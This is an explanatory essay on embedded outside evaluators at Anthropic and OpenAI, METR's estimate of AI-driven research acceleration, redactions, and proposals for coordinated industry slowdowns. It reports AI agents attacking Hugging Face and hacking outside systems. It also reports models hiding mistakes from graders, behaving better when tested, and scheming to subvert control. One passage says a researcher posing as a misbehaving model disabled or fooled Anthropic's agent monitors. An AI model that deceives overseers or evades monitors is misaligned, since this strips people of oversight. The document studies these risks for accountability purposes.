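Anthropic's trustees can ask for an outside review of the company's reports, but a reviewer who sees only those reports will miss whatever the company left out. In 2026 Anthropic began letting outsiders inspect its systems directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has staff there as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. Although they cannot stop a model, they can check whether the company describes its risks accurately and publish part of what they find.

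### What a test before release leaves out

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a model in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Apollo specialises in the study of scheming, in which AI models covertly work against their developers. Companies use new models for their own coding and research long before selling them, and a misaligned model could use that time to run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal OpenAI test, so testing a finished product could not have caught them.

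Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures. A model may be safe under close monitoring but unsafe when half its work goes unwatched, and an outsider who tests only the model can't tell how closely the company monitors it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic that spring, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought a current model would find this very hard, because monitors can read a model's written reasoning and would have caught the researcher almost immediately had they been able to read the researcher's notes. Anthropic still learned about a weakness that no test of Claude would have exposed.

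Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in normal use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model with better supporting software can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who receives only the model may underestimate what the product can do.

If a model learns halfway through training to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it, an outside tester months later might receive a polished model that passes every test. An evaluator who can read the training records might notice the problem as it happens, before the company has promised anyone a launch.

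METR tried a broader kind of assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was looking for it. After the trial, METR thought regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising than assessing each model at its release.

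### The terms of October 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun working there with employee-like access. Amodei had promised this in an essay the month before, and Anthropic had signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

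Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially independent of it. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

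METR takes no money from AI developers. Donors fund its work, and Anthropic gives it free tokens, the units in which developers bill for use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in its autumn assessment, METR used most of these tokens to analyse data.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive material in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. In the spring exercise, each company could veto the publication of any non-public evidence. The companies had no editorial control over the conclusions, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own summary. The new terms therefore add less freedom than the loss of the veto suggests, because Anthropic can still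 withhold most of what it could have withheld before if the categories are broad.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which OpenAI limits what Apollo's team can see. Apollo secured the right to tell the public about those limits.

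| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company exercise, February to March 2026 | METR staff | Internal models, their raw reasoning and some non-public information | Each company approved any non-public evidence |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | About two and a half full-time staff | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
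| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six staff | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can redact within set categories, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six staff | Limited access to training, tests and internal use | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the one large banks have with the examiners who work inside them, though banks have to admit their examiners and Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

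### The August Risk Report

A dispute over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest evidence of what METR's access can achieve. Anthropic can cross the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated research if AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems, and AI systems that build their successors have more opportunities to corrupt those successors.

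METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May 2026, when it reviewed the argument in the February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. In response, Anthropic planned changes to the public report.

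Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but the company seemed less confident in that rating, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because models now did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure how much they had improved. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

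Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

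The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A company that reports only whether its estimate is above or below a threshold can be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of a catastrophe, but judged it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had adopted a more detailed definition of the threshold on 8 July, a week earlier.

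### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR published a second document the same day, a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff had worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it shared more than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

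The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The interviews and other internal data supported a similar figure, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

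METR's evaluators had access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including these models makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, as a sceptic could from the public models alone. METR could also use the date on which most employees gained access to a model, which the public never learns for unreleased models.

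The estimate is still very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It had also limited its estimate to tasks that are easy to specify and grade, but AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

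*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how the figure could still be consistent with progress only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

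A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into it and how efficiently researchers' methods use that computing. If each accounted for half of earlier progress, and computing kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.

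The acceleration also means that a company loses more progress when it pauses. At twice the old pace, a six-week pause gives up what used to be twelve weeks of progress.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra notes that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the current pace of progress, and Mowshowitz says it also includes the analysis of what might slow that progress.

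Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the study harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

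If the evidence includes a recipe for faster research, publishing it could make the whole industry less safe, which is a respectable reason to withhold it. But Anthropic would also lose its lead by publishing it, so the company has a commercial motive to define the recipe broadly. In the spring exercise, METR studied whether agents might misbehave and said that, apart from exceptions it had marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. On research speed, though, the evidence that would best inform the public is also the most valuable to competitors.

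A government could see more, and Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full study. Someone with no interest in using the methods could also examine the evidence in private and decide which redactions were justified. This would protect Anthropic's secrets without letting the company decide what counts as a secret.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In August, Anthropic said publicly that its research had not yet doubled in speed. In the week of METR's publications, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

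METR may have influenced Anthropic's declaration, since Anthropic had to read the findings before publication to redact them, but the order of events does not show that it did. Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup had been close to two times since August, and Mowshowitz recalls that the company reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose foreseeable risks. Any of these could have led to the declaration without METR.

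Relying on expected progress also let Anthropic avoid settling its disagreement with METR about past progress. The threshold covers progress that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic could declare it met without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Cotra read METR's study alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

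Crossing the threshold triggers the policy's plans for security research, record-keeping and published tests, and its rule on outside review of Risk Reports that leave out important information. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic must delay a model only if the company has a clear lead or strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have good safeguards.

The policy required the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November only if one of those two competitive situations applied. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether either did, because that depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

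### Informing and triggering

METR's work informs Anthropic's executives, investors and the public, but leaves each of them free to act or not. Suppose METR found that a new model could give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and that the company's filters were weak. Under the present terms, METR could publish a warning, possibly with the details removed, and the chief executive could still launch the model. If METR's finding were a trigger, Anthropic would have to hold the model back until METR, or another body named in advance, confirmed that the filters worked.

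No frontier developer is publicly known to have agreed to this. Anthropic has given METR access and the right to publish, while OpenAI has agreed to limited assessments and, in Apollo's case, to openness about their limits. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own finding about a model can prompt an outside review, but outside reviewers cannot force a halt.

The argument over research speed shows that a trigger's wording would matter a great deal. If Anthropic had promised to act once METR found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, the models of 15 July would have been enough, though METR did not publish that judgement until November. If METR had to be confident that progress had at least doubled, even the November study would have fallen short, because its main estimate was 1.9 times the old pace and the interval reached down to 1.5. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic could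 have made more than seven months' progress by the old standard in the 118 days between 15 July and its own declaration.

There are good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators such power. METR's team was not unanimous, and a company would struggle to accept a halt that cost it billions of dollars because of an estimate that could reasonably be 1.3. A developer might also share less with an evaluator who could stop its work. Karnofsky described enormous pressure on Anthropic's own staff not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, and a binding trigger would put some of that pressure on METR.

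These objections apply most strongly to long halts over disputed forecasts, and less to short delays over something evaluators can check directly, such as whether monitors cover all internal uses of a model or whether testers can get past the weapons filters. A wrong decision in those cases would delay the company by a few weeks, and both sides could repeat the test.

### Too close, too small and removable

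In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, and that comparing METR to bank examiners is so misleading that it could discredit real oversight. The most serious objection concerns personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm would have to withdraw from an audit in similar circumstances.

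METR's funding is a related problem. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which are the developers' main product and can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces links between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation METR split from, as well as a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the funder expected the RAND money to reach METR, but concedes that this is unproven. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, used to run Coefficient Giving and is married to Daniela Amodei.

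METR's published criticism of Anthropic is the best answer to the charge that it is too close to the company, since a captive evaluator would probably have been gentler. METR wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading, that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research.

But that is a fairly easy test of METR's independence, because the finding may not have hurt Anthropic commercially. An investor could read it as evidence that the company was getting better at building its product, and Amodei had been warning about acceleration since September. A harder test would be having to tell the public that a valuable model about to go on sale was unsafe. METR has not published such a finding about Anthropic.

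Gyges also considers METR far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. Six people at a company of about 5,300 is one evaluator for roughly every 880 employees. Evaluators can examine a few important questions in depth, as METR did with about two and a half full-time staff in the autumn, but they cannot watch everything. More staff would help, as would more evaluators from other organisations, but training people to understand both the science and the company takes time.

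The last objection is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges expects METR's staff to know this and behave accordingly, and argues that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers. The evaluators have some protection because expelling METR would be embarrassing, especially just after a critical report. They have less protection against quieter methods, such as answering slowly, narrowing their access or not renewing the agreement.

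### Apollo's proposal to test specific claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove or disprove them and report the results publicly, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries.

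Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the systems that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make these claims with confidence before it can safely continue.

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
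- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect any reasoning that pointed to it.

Claims like these are easier to act on than a general judgement that risk is low. If engineers discovered that training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes from the grading software, the claim about training would be in serious doubt, and everyone would know the company had to repair it. By Apollo's reasoning, the developer could not safely continue until it did. A company could act on that reasoning by promising to stop whenever an evaluator disproved one of the claims, but OpenAI has made no such public promise for the pilot.

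Apollo also differs from METR on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of the evaluation. Fees can pay for a larger team than donors might support, but they also give the evaluator a reason to want the next contract. METR avoids that incentive, though it still needs the developer's permission to do its work.

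### The five questions applied to embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators lose no fee or shareholding if Anthropic stops a model, as long as METR and the company keep to their stated rules. They could still lose access, free tokens and friendships over a harsh report. McCandlish and the chief executive, not the evaluators, make the final judgement on risk, and both hold co-founders' stakes in Anthropic.

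Anthropic cannot overrule METR's conclusions, but it can end the arrangement or ignore the findings. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would protect the evaluators from removal, but it would not by itself make developers act on the findings.

The evaluators are a better source of information than anything else Anthropic has tried. METR learned how close the August estimate had been to the threshold, and published that finding. Trustees or directors who read METR's full evidence would no longer depend entirely on management's account. The public still depends on that account to a large extent, because Anthropic decides which evidence to redact.

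Nobody has to act on what METR finds. Crossing the acceleration threshold creates duties, but Anthropic judges when that has happened, and the duties mostly involve research, records and reviews.

Anthropic still faces pressure from its competitors' progress, and it said it redacted METR's evidence because publishing it could help rivals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle check whether each was keeping a promise to slow down, but the companies would first have to agree to do so.

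## Proposals for AI companies to slow down together

A company that wants a slower race may keep racing because it would lose customers and staff if it slowed down alone. Rivals could avoid those losses by agreeing to slow down together. Researchers published a full design for such an agreement in 2023. By autumn 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had spoken in favour of pacing AI development, but no public agreement committed them to a slower pace.

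### Why both companies race

Suppose two equally advanced companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies.

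A promise alone changes nothing, because each company would do best by promising to slow down and then secretly racing. Verification helps because it lets each company slow down only as long as the other does. Suppose a company's monthly payoff is 3 if both slow down, 4 if it races while the other slows down, and 1 if both race. If both keep an agreement to slow down for a year, each gets 36 (12 × 3). If one cheats, and the other finds out after a month and starts racing too, the cheater gets 15 (4 + 11 × 1). A company does better by cheating only if it can hide it for more than eight months.

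That result depends on the cheating company losing its advantage once its rival finds out. If a secret head start lasts, as it might when AI is helping to build better AI, even a month of cheating could be worth the risk, so inspectors would have to detect it quickly. A fixed end date also encourages cheating, because a company that cheats in the last month has no later cooperation to lose.

The table may also overstate the incentive to race. A company that fears losing control of its own models might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to slow down whenever its rival did, and would need only good evidence that the rival was slowing down.

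### A failed test that stops everyone

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed that all frontier developers should pause whenever a test reveals a sufficiently dangerous ability in one developer's model. An open letter earlier that year had called for a general moratorium, but did not tie it to test results.

Suppose a company finds, halfway through training, that its model can give a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the proposed scheme, the company stops training that model and holds back similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on their similar models. All of them restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can quickly reproduce the ability. The first company isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and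 tries to make it safer. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Under the scheme, when one company fails its own test, its rivals stop too. The company therefore loses less ground by reporting the result honestly than it would have under Anthropic's old pledge, which would have let its rivals carry on. But the rivals then have a reason to dispute the result, because another company's failed test has halted their work.

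Alaga and Schuett did not settle how dangerous an ability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be to fall under it. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not one so high that it would miss a dangerous model. They also passed on advice that, to ease commercial pressure before any test, developers should plan other work for the computers a pause would leave idle and avoid promising customers a release date.

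They described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore it when stopping is most expensive |
| Collective agreement | It has promised the other developers | The promise may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all agree to stop if any fails | The auditor needs deep access to every company |
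| Legal requirement | The law compels it | Legislators must pass and enforce the law, and foreign developers may escape it |

In the third version, the auditor's contract with each developer could let the auditor notify all the other developers. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, partly fills this role, but neither company has to stop because of METR's findings.

### The obstacle in competition law

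The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel that restricts supply to keep prices up. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within AI companies that working together would attract regulators' scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed.

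Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Companies defending a joint pause would have to make a very similar argument, that competition makes them careless.

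Courts are more tolerant when rivals set common safety standards. An agreement to release no model until testers have failed to get past its weapons filters is therefore probably legally safer than an agreement to release nothing for six months, even if both cause the same delay. Alaga and Schuett suggest that working through an independent third party might also reduce the legal risk. Some risk would remain, because courts have found conspiracies among rivals who dealt only with a common partner.

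Lawyers still disagree about whether companies need special protection from competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that this law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors and offered as one answer that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety. Even if that is true of cases that reach judgment, private parties can sue for three times their losses, and a company's lawyers may advise against a pause simply because they cannot predict the outcome.

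### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

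OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

Many of these people own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so their support is meaningful. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided against the directors who dismissed Altman. A future board that wanted to slow down could at least point to 330 colleagues who had backed the idea, publicly or anonymously. But they gave up little by signing, because they were asking for an option nobody had yet proposed to use. Support was also uneven. Anthropic's staff made up 47% of the list, and at most 18 signatories came from Elon Musk's xAI and all the other employers together.

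### What Anthropic would do alone

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

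He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training altogether. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He thought such a delay would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

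| Step in the September plan | Who has to act | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Each company | Made alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support for some forms | Depends on others |
| Coordination with authoritarian states, as far as it is possible and verifiable | Governments | Depends on others |

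Anthropic has since taken two other steps alone, its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait before using new models in research. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a concession by a company in the lead, but any slowdown long enough for Anthropic to lose that lead still depends on its competitors, for the reasons it gave when it dropped its pledge to pause.

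By November he had turned to legislation that would bind everyone, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed nobody could build AI safely.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord brought in xAI, which had contributed few if any names to the July letter.

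The signatories agreed that developers should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

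The companies in the accord did not agree to slow down. If one company's model learned during training to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it, the company would be expected to notice and repair the fault, but it could keep training in the meantime and would not have to tell its rivals. The accord resembles the voluntary version of the 2023 proposal, without the pause.

Nobody can enforce the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the published terms give no company the right to inspect another. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people and of naming someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech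 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

The president's approval would not protect the companies either if they used their meetings to agree on a pause. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse an arrangement to raise prices by showing that officials had tacitly approved it.

Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Better monitoring would not have helped much if managers were already ignoring the warnings.

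### What an agreement can reach

Every other private device so far works inside one company, so the people it empowers may still approve a risky launch for fear of a careless competitor. If the competitor has stopped as well, they have much less reason to fear it. Customers also have no newer rival model to switch to, and staff who want to work at the frontier have less reason to leave.

One partial exception is OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. That would end a race between two companies, but OpenAI would have to judge whether its rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, just when OpenAI had the most to lose by conceding.

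Amodei describes what he calls the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for publishing research or admitting evaluators. A long delay is different because it reduces the value of the shares recruits hope to receive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes its rivals race faster.

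Only an agreement between companies directly addresses the cost of a long delay. Companies managed the separate pauses of 2026 without one, but those pauses lasted only weeks. An agreement matters most for a slowdown of a year or two.

### Promises without penalties

Most of the proposals don't penalize cheating. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank examiners, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

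In the payoff example, the penalty for cheating was the rival's return to racing. This penalty requires no court, but it punishes everyone, since the companies and the public then face the danger the agreement was meant to avoid. A company might therefore tolerate some cheating rather than resume racing, and its rivals might count on that. Signatories could try to write fines into a contract, but a court would be unlikely to enforce a contract that broke competition law.

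### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the Chinese companies kept their pace, that lead would disappear in one to two years if the American companies halved theirs, or in 6 to 12 months if they stopped completely.

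This could be just enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If Lifland is right, the time provided by a purely American agreement would run out long before the work was done.

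Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a joint slowdown harder. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, and nobody can withdraw one after its release. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participating developers to keep frontier models closed, but that commitment would not bind developers who never joined.

However, the followers may not keep up their pace if the leaders slow down. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Followers who depend on this method would have less to copy. It is uncertain how much of their progress comes from distillation, so the one-to-two-year estimate could be too short.

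### Who gains from a slower race

A joint slowdown would also help the leading AI companies commercially. Each model would stay near the frontier for longer, so its maker could charge more for it and spend less on replacing it. Anthropic, which has lost revenue to price cuts, would have particular reason to welcome that. The slowdown would block new companies trying to overtake the leaders.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

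The safety argument for slowing down together can be sound even if the companies making it would benefit, and companies are more likely to keep an agreement that benefits them. Whether an agreement protects the public or profits depends on its terms. It would be much harder to abuse if it covered only dangerous abilities, left prices alone and let an outside body decide when work could resume. The leading companies would also gain less from such an agreement, so their willingness to accept it would be a fair test of their motives.

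### The five questions applied to a joint slowdown

Executives lose less by stopping when their rivals stop too, because they keep their place in the market. But they still have idle computers, cloud bills and shares in their companies. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he takes pressure from shareholders seriously. According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

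Each company's own leaders would decide whether to honour an agreement to slow down, and rivals could not remove or overrule them. A shared auditor could take over part of that decision, but a company could refuse to renew the auditor's contract unless the law required an auditor.

Each developer controls its own test results. Its rivals have the strongest motive to check those results, but they are also the people it least wants to show them to, because the results may reveal how to build a better model. Evaluators who work inside several companies could keep those secrets while confirming that a training run had stopped.

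Coordinated pausing includes a trigger for a pause, but no group of developers is publicly known to have adopted it. Under the accord, companies are expected to fix problems, but they have no deadline and do not have to stop in the meantime.

Companies that joined and could verify that the others were slowing down would face much less competitive pressure from one another. They would still face pressure from developers in China and from anyone building on open-weight models, and it would grow as these competitors caught up.

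## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

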